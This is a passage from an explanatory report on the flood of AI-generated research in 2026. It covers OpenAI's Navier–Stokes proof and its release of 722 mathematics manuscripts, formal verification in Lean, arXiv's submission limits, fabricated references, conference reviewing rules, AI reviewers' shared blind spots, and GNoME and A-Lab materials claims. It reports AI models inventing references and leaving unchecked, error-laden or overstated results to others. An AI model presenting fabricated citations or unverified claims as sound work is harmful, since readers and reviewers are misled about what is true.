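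### The official problem and the one mathematicians cared about

*The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) reports that by 20 September someone outside OpenAI had rebuilt the Lean proof and examined its axioms. Nobody had yet announced an independent check that its statements match Clay's C and D, but Bastounis and colleagues searched the code for mismatches and do not allege one in the main theorem. The Clay Institute said on 11 September that the problem "has apparently been settled", and that it would deliberately take its time evaluating the work and assigning credit. OpenAI does not intend to claim the prize.

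Another reason many mathematicians were disappointed is that most of them had been thinking about fluids with no outside force, the case in statements A and B. Howlett's *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* quotes Luis Silvestre of the University of Chicago, who considers the Clay problem settled but says that "the most important problem is unsolved". On 18 September three mathematicians posted a proof that OpenAI's method can't be extended to the case without a force, because the blow-up disappears when the force is removed. Diego Córdoba, who helped develop the approach that uses a force, thinks it makes complete sense to include one, since every known fluid is under some outside force. But the force in OpenAI's proof is unlike anything in nature.

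Fefferman explicitly included the outside force, so OpenAI answered one of the questions the Clay Institute had posed. In the misstated Erdős problems, by contrast, a wording error let an AI system answer a question nobody had meant to ask. The disagreement here is about significance, which is Kallel and El Louadi's third layer, and a closer reading of the Lean code would not resolve it. As of December 2026, the theorem for a fluid with an outside force is proved, but the question is still open for a fluid without one.

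## OpenAI's release of 722 mathematical manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, the day Bastounis and colleagues published their comparison of two passages in the Navier–Stokes proof, OpenAI released another 722 manuscripts. It grouped them into 372 families and claimed full or partial solutions to longstanding problems across mathematics. One contains a claimed proof that five colours are not enough to colour the plane so that points one unit apart always differ in colour. Another contains a claimed proof that no program can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in fractions. An unreleased model produced all the manuscripts, and each lists OpenAI, not a person, as its author.

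### What OpenAI had checked

OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), so it claims some success on roughly one in eleven. Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most results came from a single prompt to a single agent. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that an average result took about as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. That figure measures computation, not elapsed time, and doesn't seem to include the failed attempts.

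Counts of the formal proofs disagree. DeMillo and Lipton (2026) report in *The Industrialization of Noise* that 162 manuscripts, or 22%, have a Lean proof. Liu (2026) writes in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* that only about half of the manuscripts were unverified at release. The 162 may instead be a count of families, in which case 44% of families have a Lean proof. In *What the Machine Invented*, Xie (2026) examined 38 families with especially prominent problems and recorded a formal proof of the main theorem for 19, but did not compile any of the proofs. Depending on which count is right, about 360 to 560 manuscripts had no formal proof.

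*OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a reading list on the computer scientist Lance Fortnow's website, quotes OpenAI's warning in the repository that "some of the unformalized results could have issues". Even the repository's catalogue of formal proofs lists their review status as "unchecked", which suggests nobody had systematically compared the formal statements with the original problems. OpenAI had consulted an independent advisory group at the Institute for Advanced Study about how to release the results, but its announcement doesn't mention any mathematician refereeing them.

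OpenAI had already needed outside help to identify its correct proofs. In February, eleven mathematicians published ten questions from their own research in a project named First Proof. Bessis's *The fall of the theorem economy* quotes an account that OpenAI could not tell which of its answers were correct. Experts eventually accepted about five. The October model was much stronger, so that failure rate does not apply to it, but OpenAI again left other people to determine which of the unformalised manuscripts were correct.

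### Errors and confirmations

The first withdrawals came within a day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error invalidated the argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others depended on. According to Liu, OpenAI also revised fourteen manuscripts within days. DeMillo and Lipton accuse the company of making these changes quietly, but it explained the withdrawals in a public log and has published protocols for revising papers and adding citations.

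These 17 manuscripts are 2.4% of the release, but that is a poor estimate of the error rate because any errors in unread manuscripts have not been recorded.

A closer look at a small sample found far more mistakes. The group behind OSVerify, which includes Liu, used this AI checker to examine 11 OpenAI preprints. OSVerify, which uses the method of Nie and colleagues, found mistakes in all 11. Experts confirmed the mistakes, but the main conclusions still held. If the 11 had been a random sample, one could be 95% confident that more than three-quarters of the manuscripts contain a mistake of some kind. Most such mistakes may be harmless. Bessis points out that published human papers are also full of errors, which readers can usually repair because the ideas are sound.

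Some prominent results come with a Lean proof that others can check. One is that a computer can multiply two large *n* × *n* matrices in about *n*^2.25 arithmetic steps. Xie lists a formal proof of this result but did not compile it.

One of the claimed theorems is that the zeta function and the Dirichlet L-functions have no zeros with real part above 7/8. This is now known to be true because it follows from the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which Alpöge and Claude proved in November. OpenAI's own proof could still contain an error.

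Some of the ideas were not new. Xie lists "rediscovery without citation" as one of eleven patterns that recur in the 38 families, and notes where the closest earlier work is missing from the references. These judgements are provisional, because an AI did the initial reading of each family and the literature searches were incomplete.

Nobody seems to have published a count of how many manuscripts people had read by December. Published reviews cover a few dozen, and several hundred manuscripts probably still had neither a published review nor a formal proof. OpenAI has promised to add more formal proofs.

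### How long it would take to read everything

The table shows the estimated time needed to read the 719 manuscripts left after the withdrawals, assuming one reader per manuscript and 1,800 working hours a year. The last column divides the total among the roughly 8,000 academic research mathematicians in the United States (Braverman, *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*, 2026).

| Assumed hours per manuscript | Total hours | Work-years | Hours per US research mathematician |
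|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7,190 | 4 | 0.9 |
| 40 | 28,760 | 16 | 3.6 |
| 200 | 143,800 | 80 | 18 |

A specialist might need forty hours, or one working week, to check a manuscript fully. That figure is a guess, and is about 13 times the model's three hours. Some manuscripts are 170–200 pages long and could take much longer. Ten hours might be enough to form an opinion of a short one, but not to check it properly.

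Sixteen work-years is manageable for a whole profession, but mathematicians can't divide the reading evenly. A number theorist can't take over half the reading from an expert in operator algebras. If a manuscript took 200 hours to check and only ten people could properly judge it, the work would average 20 hours per person, and the same ten might have several other manuscripts in their field to check.

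### DeMillo and Lipton's argument

Richard DeMillo and Richard Lipton first argued in 1979, with Alan Perlis, that proof is a social process. Their target then was the hope of making software trustworthy through formal proofs. They now call OpenAI's release "industrial pollution" of mathematics. Their argument rests on three premises:

1. A theorem becomes mathematical knowledge only after people have read, criticised, simplified and reused it.
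2. Mathematicians have limited attention for this work.
3. A bulk release takes up their attention faster than they can separate the good results from the bad.

They conclude that such releases damage the process by which proofs become knowledge.

The premise that knowledge needs readers conflates knowing that a theorem is true with understanding why. It is persuasive about understanding, since nobody can teach a proof or adapt its methods without having studied it. But people can know a theorem is true before they understand it, which makes the premise much less persuasive about truth. Checkers confirmed the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in a day, before anyone could explain it.

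DeMillo and Lipton doubt that a formal proof settles even the truth of a theorem, partly because someone has to choose the definitions. In the 18th century, Euler argued that a solid with flat faces always has *V* − *E* + *F* = 2, where *V*, *E* and *F* count its corners, edges and faces. But a solid shaped like a picture frame gives 0, and a cube with a hollow inside can give 4. Mathematicians took about a hundred more years to define the solids for which the formula holds. AI-written definitions can also be wrong, so someone has to check them, but that is usually much less work than reading the proof.

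They also object that the checker is software, and they fear that one undetected contradiction in a shared library would let people formally prove anything. The first concern is legitimate, since the false disproof of the Collatz conjecture passed both Lean's kernel and an outside checker. But they attribute the double failure to a blind spot the two programs shared, whereas de Moura traced it to two unrelated bugs. They are also wrong that a reader has to trust the model that wrote the proof, because a kernel applies the same rules whoever wrote it. Their prediction that formal provers will always reject proofs of truly interesting theorems is hard to reconcile with the Riemann hypothesis.

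The reading estimates show that attention is limited. Kallel and El Louadi contrast the unit distance counterexample, which nine mathematicians digested and Timothy Gowers was willing to recommend to a leading journal, with the ten results that OpenAI released together in August. This contrast is consistent with each result getting less attention in a larger release, although the unit distance problem was also unusually well known. AI reviewers like OSVerify can save specialists some time by finding errors before the specialists start reading.

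The premise about bulk release is the weakest. DeMillo and Lipton themselves insist that mathematicians have no duty to read what a company posts on GitHub, and manuscripts they ignore take up hardly any of their attention. A more plausible harm is that announcing a solution removes the reward for working on the problem. Bessis once announced what he considers his best theorem in a remark on the last slide of a talk, and never wrote out the proof. He now thinks claiming the result left no one else with an incentive to write it up.

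A release of hundreds of claimed solutions could discourage further work in entire research areas. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) cites a Le Monde headline quoting the complaint "They have annihilated my field of research". Terence Tao, whom DeMillo and Lipton quote, likewise warns that undigested machine solutions discourage people from looking for more illuminating proofs. But a correct solution would have had some of this effect even if OpenAI had published only that one.

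So far, the release has also prompted the kind of work DeMillo and Lipton value. *The Work of Mathematical Production in the Age of AI* (2026) describes seminars on individual results, explanations written by people, and attempts to generalise the theorems. It also reports a persistent feeling of loss because the manuscripts lack the usual signs that an author understood the argument.

### Is trusting Lean an appeal to authority?

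Benjamin Friedman, a postdoctoral mathematician in Montreal, accepts theorems that Lean has checked but calls doing so "basically an appeal to authority". In *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), a post on the mathematicians' group blog Proofs and Prompts, he argues that he doesn't know a result is true until he has studied it and convinced himself.

He uses an example from Bessis to show how this kind of doubt helps. Someone who hears that a straight line meets a circle in at most two points can try to picture a line that meets it in three. Failing to picture one gives them a reason to believe the claim and a better feel for circles, neither of which a formal certificate provides.

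Friedman is right about what an individual mathematician knows, but his point also applies to ordinary papers, since mathematicians regularly use published theorems whose proofs they haven't read. Someone who doubts a Lean check can repeat it with a different program instead of rereading the proof, as they would have to if they doubted a referee. Readers of the unformalised manuscripts can't yet rely on either check.

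### The case for publishing unread results

Readers can search a collection of proofs for useful ideas without checking every proof. Xie calls such ideas "instruments" and has extracted new lemmas, constructions and methods from the 38 families. One lemma came from a manuscript about three-layer circuits of AND and OR gates. Xie combined it with older techniques to get a lower bound on the number of gates needed in circuits with any fixed number of layers, three or more.

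This is evidence that the manuscripts can be useful before specialists have absorbed them. But anyone who builds on a lemma needs to check its proof, because a mistake in it would undermine the new theorem too. For example, OpenAI withdrew two manuscripts because they depended on a faulty construction.

Withholding the results would also have had drawbacks. OpenAI had already said on 21 September, in *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, that its model had resolved more than 100 longstanding open problems. Until the company published the details, anyone starting work on an open problem risked spending months on one the model had already solved, and outsiders couldn't check the manuscripts for errors.

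These are good reasons to publish, but they don't require publishing everything on one day. OpenAI could have listed the claimed theorems first, then released the manuscripts with formal proofs, and added the others as somebody checked them. People would have known which problems it claimed to have solved, and specialists would have had less to sort through at once. But nobody outside the company could have examined the later proofs in the meantime.

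### What mathematicians want from a proof

Twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, objected to the race for solutions 25 days before the release. Their declaration, which Tao (2026) published as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, accepts that AI can solve major open problems. It received more than 7,000 signatures within a week.

According to the Chinese business outlet 第一财经's *25位菲尔兹奖得主联合警告* (2026), the 25 Fields medallists argue that solving problems is a tool for understanding and only a proxy for it. AI companies optimise this proxy by using the number of solved problems as a benchmark. Hasty announcements leave too little time to write the proof well, identify its new ideas and credit earlier work. The medallists also worry about students, who develop as researchers by working on problems.

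With its October release, OpenAI addressed some of the complaints about process by publishing a protocol for citations and promising to fund workshops on understanding major AI results. But it also released hundreds of results before anyone had written good explanations of them, which is close to what the declaration had warned against. A group organised by Abhinav Nellore and three other mathematicians found the write-ups hard to understand and some of the citations incomplete.

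Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, expects the medallists' objections to become less convincing over time. He argues in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026) that the standards for understanding have changed before. The classification of finite simple groups, for example, takes up thousands of pages, more than any one person can fully absorb. Nguyen thinks mathematicians can interpret AI proofs collectively in the same way. That may well be possible for a few important proofs, but it is unclear who would do it for hundreds at a time.

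Mark Braverman of Princeton University suggests that mathematicians should decide which results deserve the effort. In the past, proving a hard theorem usually settled whether the work was important. Now that machines can produce such proofs in bulk, he wants the community to decide openly what counts as good research and which questions are worth discussing. He compares this to the price of gold. If someone learned to make gold cheaply, the price would fall, and no one would accuse the appraisers of cheating.

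Specialists could sort the 719 manuscripts by their theorem statements, which are often enough to judge within minutes whether an answer would matter. People could then save the long readings for results they want to understand. The less interesting manuscripts would stay unread, and any errors in them would do little harm until somebody tried to use them.

### ProofForum and other ways to sort the manuscripts

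DeMillo and Lipton challenge AI developers to do the first part of the work by choosing one theorem, submitting an abstract to a meeting of the American Mathematical Society, and sending someone who can explain the proof and answer questions. The society accepts all reasonable abstracts, so a place on the programme wouldn't certify the result. The test would show whether a person takes responsibility for the claim, as does the Linux kernel's rule about answering questions. Presenting all 372 families this way would take years of meetings, but they would be content with one interesting result.

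Marco Trombetti of the University of Naples proposed a public site for AI-generated proofs two weeks before OpenAI's release. *ProofForum* (Trombetti, 2026) describes a site where people can post these proofs and readers can point out gaps, identify earlier solutions, suggest simpler arguments and eventually certify a proof. The site could record separately who generated a proof, who checked it and who made it understandable. It would also show what AI systems had already tried, so others wouldn't use computing time on the same attempt.

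Trombetti has posted on ProofForum AI-generated solutions to problems from the Kourovka Notebook, a collection of open problems in group theory, without checking every detail himself. He doesn't say how many proofs others have reviewed. Without enough reviewers, ProofForum would just move the backlog to another website. Credit for checking could attract reviewers. Liu would go further and rank the people who understand an AI solution and explain it above those who obtained it.

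Trombetti also mentions Palomar, a registry of mathematics verified in Lean. It suits results with formal proofs but can't help a reader decide whether an unformalised argument is sound. *OpenAI Math Collection* sorts 103 of the 372 families by subject and marks those with a Lean proof, which helps readers find the manuscripts they are qualified to judge.

The project aimed most directly at the release is *oai-math-revised*, a public repository for rewriting OpenAI's papers. Nellore, Schmitt and colleagues (2026) invited everyone from students to professors to improve the explanations and citations. When they announced the project on 24 October, they were still recruiting reviewers and asked volunteers which subjects they could cover.

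## arXiv and peer review: limiting how many papers arrive

OpenAI put its 722 manuscripts on GitHub, where nobody had to screen them first. Researchers more often send new work to a preprint server, a website that publishes papers before a journal has reviewed them. The largest is arXiv, which covers physics, mathematics, computer science and several other fields. Volunteers screen submissions before arXiv announces them, so each AI-written paper takes some of their time.

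### What arXiv's moderators check

arXiv's moderators have advanced degrees in their subjects. They decide whether a paper is in the right category, whether its authors prepared it carefully, and whether it contains original research that would interest the field. They may reject papers that are plagiarized or obviously falsified. They don't referee the argument or send authors comments.

Reviewers for a journal or conference are supposed to go much further than moderators. The organisers of the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a large machine-learning conference, say that reviewers judge a paper's correctness, meaning whether convincing evidence supports its main claims, and its significance, meaning whether the finding is new, unexpected and important. They call correctness mostly objective but warn that verifying it can take a huge amount of work. Moderation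 is closer to triage, and the claims in a paper that passes it still need to be checked.

arXiv has about 300 moderators, according to Cutts (2026), in *Publishing a paper a week is a bad thing, actually*. If they had shared September's submissions evenly, each would have had about 135 to look at, or six every working day. Even at five minutes a paper, that is 11 hours of unpaid work a month.

### Two papers a month

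arXiv received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. The first doubling took eight years and the second took two. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, gives these figures in announcing that arXiv would limit how many papers a person can submit. She adds that September's papers generated almost 9,000 support tickets for staff and moderators, about one for every four or five papers.

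Boboris explains that before AI, there was a practical limit to how many papers someone could write, and moderators restrained the few who went well beyond it. Nobody now knows what a reasonable rate is. arXiv calls the new rule a "stopgap" while it works that out and improves its tools.

Since 1 October 2026, each submitter may send arXiv two new papers per calendar month and have no more than three active at once. The Chinese technology writer 闻乐 (2026) explains that the monthly limit covers all of arXiv's categories together, with no exception for conference deadlines. Rejected papers still count because moderators have spent time on them, but papers that the submitter deletes before arXiv announces them do not. A paper counts only towards its submitter's limit, not its co-authors' limits.

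arXiv had already tried narrower rules. Gault (2026) lists a ban in late 2025 on most review articles and position papers in computer science, and a rule from January 2026 that new authors need an endorsement from an established one. He also quotes Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, as saying that a small proportion of authors submit many low-quality papers and take up "a disproportionate fraction of the moderators' time". Some of these are "thin papers of narrow scope", and others are slices of a single study.

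### Why the limit hardly shows in the totals

In October, the first month under the limit, arXiv received 42,152 submissions, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). That was another record, 4% above September, which had the same number of weekdays. The limit may still have reduced submissions, but only from people who would otherwise have sent more than two, and they account for little of the growth.

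Contaldi (2026), a physicist at Imperial College London, worked this out for mathematics, where submissions grew fastest. He used only counts, dates and author names, because he doesn't trust programs that claim to detect AI text. The number of papers in a month is

papers = authors × papers per author ÷ authors per paper

so each factor can explain part of an increase. The table covers mathematics papers not also listed under computer science. The shares are calculated from logarithms, which lets them add up to 100%.

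| | September 2025 | September 2026 | Share of the growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | 3,945 | 8,203 | |
| Distinct authors | 8,267 | 13,536 | 67% |
| Papers per author | 1.11 | 1.27 | 18% |
| Authors per paper | 2.33 | 2.09 | 15% |

Two-thirds of the growth came from having more authors, most of whom sent one or two papers and would not be affected by the limit. Contaldi also calculated that the limit could have held back at most 23.5% of the September 2026 papers, the share that had an author with three or more papers that month. The real effect must be well below that, because those authors could still have submitted two papers each and had their co-authors submit others.

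Prolific authors have become more common in mathematics. Nee, Zhong and Ni (2026), in *The Generative AI Gold Rush in Theoretical and Computational Research*, compared January to August of 2025 with the same months of 2026. The share of authors with at least five papers rose from 2.45% to 3.80%, and the share with at least ten rose from 0.21% to 0.49%. But ten papers in eight months averages 1.25 a month, so an author who spread them out could keep up that pace without reaching the limit.

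The limit may still help the moderators. In September one name appeared on 12 mathematics papers, and if the people who submit that many also submit the worst ones, stopping them would save more time than the number of papers alone would lead us to expect. Dietterich implied this in his complaint. Public data can't confirm it, because they don't show who submitted each paper or how long a moderator spent on it.

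### Who has to wait

The blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to get round the rule by having different members submit. Researchers who work alone can't do this, so the rule is hardest on the productive ones, including careful researchers with a backlog of finished work. People working alone are also writing a growing share of the papers. Contaldi found that single-author papers in mathematics rose by 70% between the first nine months of 2025 and the same months of 2026, while papers with several authors rose by 33%.

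Avasthi (2026) objects that the amount of science entering the record each month now depends on human bandwidth instead of on how much science people are doing. That is a fair description of the rule, which treats a third paper the same whether it is good or bad. But the moderators' time limited the flow before October too. Dietterich says that good papers could wait days or weeks behind bad ones, so the old system also delayed careful authors, including those who submitted only one paper. A limit of 24 papers a year seems a small sacrifice if it shortens the queue, but October's total gives little reason to expect that it will.

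### References to papers that don't exist

arXiv also punishes people for what they submit. An author can lose access for a year if a paper contains what its scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, calls "incontrovertible evidence of hallucinatory AI generation", as CERN Courier (2026) reports. The evidence might be a reference to a paper that doesn't exist, or a leftover note in which the model tells the author to fill in the real numbers from an experiment. Some suspended authors must then get their next papers through peer review before arXiv will take them, typically three.

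Invented references are good evidence of carelessness because anyone can look up the cited paper, and an author who had read the list could have noticed them. Journals also publish papers that contain them. The Next Web describes an audit by Columbia University researchers, published in *The Lancet* in May 2026, that examined 126 million references in 2.5 million biomedical papers from PubMed Central, an archive mostly of journal articles.

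| Period | Papers with at least one fabricated reference |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 1 in 2,828 |
| 2025 | 1 in 458 |
| First seven weeks of 2026 | 1 in 277 |

The share grew tenfold but was still under 0.4%. It is a poor estimate of how many papers have AI-written text, since a model can cite real papers, and newer models that look up their sources should invent fewer references. An invented reference shows that neither the authors nor the reviewers looked up everything on the list, but it doesn't prove that the paper's result is wrong. The papers in the audit have about 50 references each, so a reviewer who spent a minute on each reference would need about 50 minutes to check them all. A program can do most of that search, but someone should look at the references it can't find, because a badly mistyped title can resemble an invented one.

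Preprint servers have the same problem. *Ban for Authors Submitting AI Content…* reports a study that found nearly 150,000 hallucinated references in papers posted to four of these servers in 2025.

In *Ban for Authors Submitting AI Content 'Welcome but Unenforceable'*, Reese Richardson, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, doubts that punishment can work when there are so many dubious submissions.

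### Conferences run short of reviewers

Cutts notes that several journals and conferences now limit submissions too. Unusually, ICLR's organisers published data to justify their rules for 2027. The conference relies on authors to review one another's papers, but about 20% of the submissions in 2026 had no author qualified to review, so they added to the reviewing workload without contributing any reviewers.

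For 2027, people without a qualified reviewer among their co-authors may submit only one paper. Nobody may be an author on more than 20 papers, a limit that fewer than 0.2% of authors exceeded the year before. About 40% of the papers with no qualified reviewer among their authors came from people who had submitted several such papers. These made up 8% of all submissions, but the one-paper limit would remove only some of them, since each author may keep one.

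Before full review, the organisers rejected a quarter of the papers submitted without a reviewer. They accepted the rest at about half the rate of papers with one. These rates give an estimate of what banning all papers without a reviewer would have done. Out of 100 submissions, 20 had no reviewer. Fifteen of those went to full review, and about as many were accepted as would have been from 7.5 papers with a reviewer. If nearly all of the other 80 also went to full review, a ban would have saved about 16% of the reviewing and lost about 9% of the accepted papers. Allowing one paper per newcomer avoids most of that loss.

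The organisers admit that the rule will hurt some good researchers, such as those established in other fields and junior ones with a backlog of strong papers. It also gives authors who need a qualified reviewer a reason to offer authorship to one who did none of the work, and the organisers are watching for such "gift authorships".

### More papers, or worse ones?

There is very strong evidence that the number of papers has grown faster, and fairly good evidence that AI is responsible. Contaldi found that growth outside computer science stayed at its usual 8% a year until late 2025, then jumped soon after companies released models that could work for long periods by themselves. The increase was largest in fields where people can do all the work at a desk. In high-energy physics, growth in theory papers rose from 4% to 22% a year, while growth in experimental papers slowed from 14% to 11%.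 For Contaldi's own paper, Claude Opus 5.5 retrieved the data, did the analysis and drafted the text in under four hours. He thinks the work would otherwise have taken at least a week.

An earlier study estimated that scientists who start using language models post 24% to 89% more papers. It dated each scientist's start from their first abstract that looked AI-written, which is more likely to appear in a month when they post many papers. Critics found that the same rule produces an apparent increase even with made-up starting dates, so those percentages are unreliable.

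None of these counts measures quality. Nee and colleagues distinguish the volume of papers from their value, which they say depends on correctness, novelty, robustness and reuse, among other things. Much of this takes years to observe. Sigurðsson reports that arXiv's rejection rate has risen, and that the number of papers held for closer review has risen faster. This suggests that the average quality of submissions has fallen, though stricter rules and better detection would also raise both figures. ICLR's acceptance rates compare two groups in a single year, so they cannot show a trend.

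Average quality can also fall while the number of good papers rises. Suppose 10% of 20,000 monthly submissions used to be worthless, and now 30% of 40,000 are. Readers would get 28,000 worthwhile papers a month instead of 18,000, but moderators would have to find 12,000 worthless ones instead of 2,000.

### AI reviewers and their blind spots

If AI can write papers in hours, it can presumably review them in minutes, and some reviewers already use it to do so. Contaldi cites an estimate that AI alone wrote 21% of the reviews at a major machine-learning conference in late 2025. If those reviews were distributed at random and each paper had three reviews, about half of the papers got at least one written by AI. The estimate depends on a tool that detects AI-written text, and reviews that people secretly hand over to AI are poor evidence of what a carefully designed AI reviewer could do.

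In the trial by Nie and colleagues, the best filter rejected no valid research-level solutions but missed about four in ten of the invalid ones. An editor could use such a filter to reject papers, but would be unwise to accept a paper just because it passed. Ordinary papers are also harder to judge than solutions to problems with known answers. OSVerify flagged every OpenAI preprint it examined, and a tool that flags every paper doesn't help an editor choose between them unless it also shows which mistakes matter.

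The trial used a fixed set of solutions, whereas authors can revise and try again. If an AI reviewer catches a certain flawed paper 80% of the time, with the result varying at random between runs, an author who submits it five times unchanged has a 67% chance of getting it through at least once. arXiv slows this down by counting rejected papers towards a monthly limit, but the limit doesn't help if the author can run the same model at home. Sigurðsson says that arXiv's screening tools have a short useful life for a related reason, because AI models change and users react to whatever arXiv does.

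Honest authors cause a subtler problem when they check their papers with AI before submitting. Suppose 100 papers out of 1,000 contain a serious error, and the authors use an AI checker to find and correct 80 of the errors. The journal's own AI checker would also have found 80 of the original 100, but how many of the remaining 20 it finds depends on whether it misses the same errors as the authors' checker.

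| Errors that both checkers miss | Remaining errors the journal's checker finds | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|
| 4 (the misses are independent) | 16 of 20 | 4 |
| 15 | 5 of 20 | 15 |
| 20 (the misses are identical) | 0 of 20 | 20 |

In every row, the journal's checker would catch 80% of the original errors. But it sees the papers only after the authors have removed the errors that were easy for an AI to find. In the middle row, a human reviewer who catches only 40% of errors, but whose misses are unrelated to the AI's, would find eight of the remaining 20, more than the checker would.

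False alarms make the difference larger. If the journal's checker also flags 10% of the 980 sound papers, it produces 98 false alarms. With independent misses, 16 of its 114 alarms are real, or 14%. In the middle row, only 5 of 103 are real, about the same share as among curl's security reports at their worst. An editor has to read all 103 to find those five.

To find out what an AI reviewer would add, a journal should therefore test it on papers that authors have already checked with AI, and have people examine a random sample of the papers it passes. A model from a different company may help, but it can learn the same mistakes from the same literature. A program that looks up every reference, reruns the code or checks a formal proof is a safer addition, because it doesn't depend on a language model's assessment of the argument.

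## Predicted materials: GNoME, the A-Lab and what was really made

Checking a predicted material takes longer than looking up a reference or rerunning code, which a program can do in minutes. Someone has to mix the ingredients, heat them and identify the product. In November 2023 Google DeepMind announced 2.2 million predicted crystals, and a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, California, reported making 41 new compounds in 17 days. The two results suggested that robots might soon test predictions almost as fast as computers made them. Chemists who re-examined the laboratory's data concluded that none of the compounds was new, and the laboratory's team later said it had meant only that the compounds were new to its software.

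### What "stable" means in a prediction

The predictions concern inorganic crystals, which are solids such as salts, oxides and alloys whose atoms repeat in a regular pattern. A program generates a candidate crystal, for example by swapping one element in a known crystal for a similar one, and then calculates its energy. The standard method is density functional theory (DFT), which approximates how the electrons in a material behave. To count as stable, the crystal must have a lower energy than anything else the same atoms could form, including mixtures of other compounds.

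Suppose elements A and B have only one known compound, AB, with an energy of −400 millielectronvolts (meV) per atom relative to the pure elements. A program proposes A₃B. Its four atoms could instead separate into two atoms of pure A and one unit of AB, with an average energy of −200 meV per atom. If the calculated energy of A₃B is −150 meV per atom, it will tend to break up. If the energy is −230, A₃B is stable by 30 meV per atom.

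On a graph of energy against the share of B, these thresholds are straight lines that join the lowest points, and together they form the convex hull. A crystal on the hull counts as stable, but only against the competitors that somebody has proposed. If another researcher proposes A₂B and calculates its energy as −320, then A₃B could separate into A and A₂B, whose average energy is −240. A₃B's energy is still −230, but it is no longer stable because the mixture's energy is lower.

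The calculation also assumes absolute zero, but chemists make most of these materials in a furnace. Heat favours disorder, in which two elements share the same set of positions at random. Stability at high temperature depends on the free energy, and sharing positions equally between two elements lowers it by *kT* ln 2 per shared position, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* the absolute temperature. At 1,000 °C that is about 76 meV, more than enough to cancel the margin in the example. An ordinary DFT calculation needs a definite atom in each position, so the big databases contain only ordered crystals. About half of the measured crystals in the main reference collection have some disorder of this kind, as Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues (2026) note in *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions*.

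### 380,000 predictions and one robotic laboratory

DeepMind's GNoME avoided most of the slow DFT calculations. According to a 2025 feature in Nature, a machine-learning model trained on existing DFT results estimated how stable a new structure would be. DFT then checked the most promising structures, and the model was trained further on the results. According to the GNoME paper, *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery*, earlier work had found 48,000 crystals that were stable by calculation. Merchant and Cubuk (2023), in *Millions of new materials discovered with deep learning*, announced 2.2 million new crystals, 380,000 of them stable. All 2.2 million were below the old hull, but most were unstable relative to other new crystals, as A₃B was once A₂B appeared. Google called the result "equivalent to nearly 800 years' worth of knowledge", as quoted in 404 Media's *Is Google's AI Actually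 Discovering 'Millions of New Materials?'*.

The A-Lab, a robotic laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, took its targets from an older database, the Materials Project, and cross-checked them against DeepMind's. Its team looked for entries marked "theoretical" that were on the hull or within 10 meV of it, and left out radioactive, toxic and very rare elements. Of the 432 candidates that remained, 146 were expected to survive in open air. From these the team chose 58 whose ingredients it could easily get. Software trained on published recipes proposed up to five ways to make each one. Robots mixed the powders, heated them, ground up the product and measured it with X-rays. If the target made up less than half of the product, another program suggested a better recipe.

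*An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) reports success with 41 of 58 targets. The A-Lab tried 3.4 targets a day. At that rate, one such laboratory would need about 305 years to try the 380,000 materials that GNoME predicted to be stable. A hundred laboratories would need about three years if the A-Lab's methods suited every compound, but many compounds would not suit them.

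### What chemists found in GNoME's list

The chemists Cheetham and Seshadri (2024) asked in *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?* whether GNoME's entries were new, believable and useful. They read the first 250 of 2,047 entries in an online archive, then picked ten at random from the full list of 384,870 stable structures.

Usefulness was the easiest to judge. More than 18,000 entries contain promethium, actinium or protactinium, radioactive elements available only in tiny amounts. Another 23,529 contain technetium, neptunium or plutonium. Together these make up 11% of the list, and a search for six element symbols would have removed them.

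Some of the other entries were hard to believe. The predicted crystal of TbSmF₃₀ has so much fluorine that it contains loose fluorine molecules, which no known fluoride does. Far more often, GNoME put two nearly identical elements in separate positions. In TbSmSeO₂, for example, terbium and samarium occupy separate positions, though their atoms are so alike that they would almost certainly mix. The mixed version has the same structure as a known lanthanum compound.

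Separating interchangeable elements makes a crystal less symmetrical, so the problem should be visible across the whole list. The two most common symmetry types among measured crystals account for about 16% of those crystals, but only 2.3% of GNoME's structures. This comparison is stronger evidence than the individual examples because it covers every entry.

Cheetham and Seshadri traced all ten of their random entries to structures already in the reference collection. The entries could still be new compounds, because a known structure can hold a new combination of elements. Cheetham and Seshadri were impressed that GNoME had found a new composition for one complicated type of alloy, and they thought most of the predicted compositions were credible. But they had not yet found a strikingly new compound, and they objected to calling any of the entries materials before someone had shown a use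 for one.

DeepMind replied in Nature that other researchers had independently made more than 700 of the predicted compounds. So some of the predictions are right, but this doesn't give a success rate, because nobody knows how many of the others people have tried and failed to make. Ekin Dogus Cubuk, who co-led the work, accepted that many of the ordered structures would turn out to be disordered and described GNoME as a signpost for further research. Johannes Margraf of the University of Bayreuth and his colleagues had estimated, using a model trained on measured crystals, that 80–84% of GNoME's stable compounds would be disordered.

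### How the A-Lab's products got the wrong names

The A-Lab identified its products by X-ray diffraction. A powdered crystal scatters X-rays strongly at certain angles, producing a pattern of peaks whose angles and strengths depend on how its atoms are arranged. A neural network trained on simulated patterns proposed which substances were in the sample. A second program then calculated the pattern those substances should give and adjusted details such as the spacing of the atoms until the calculated pattern matched the measured one as closely as possible. This process is called Rietveld refinement.

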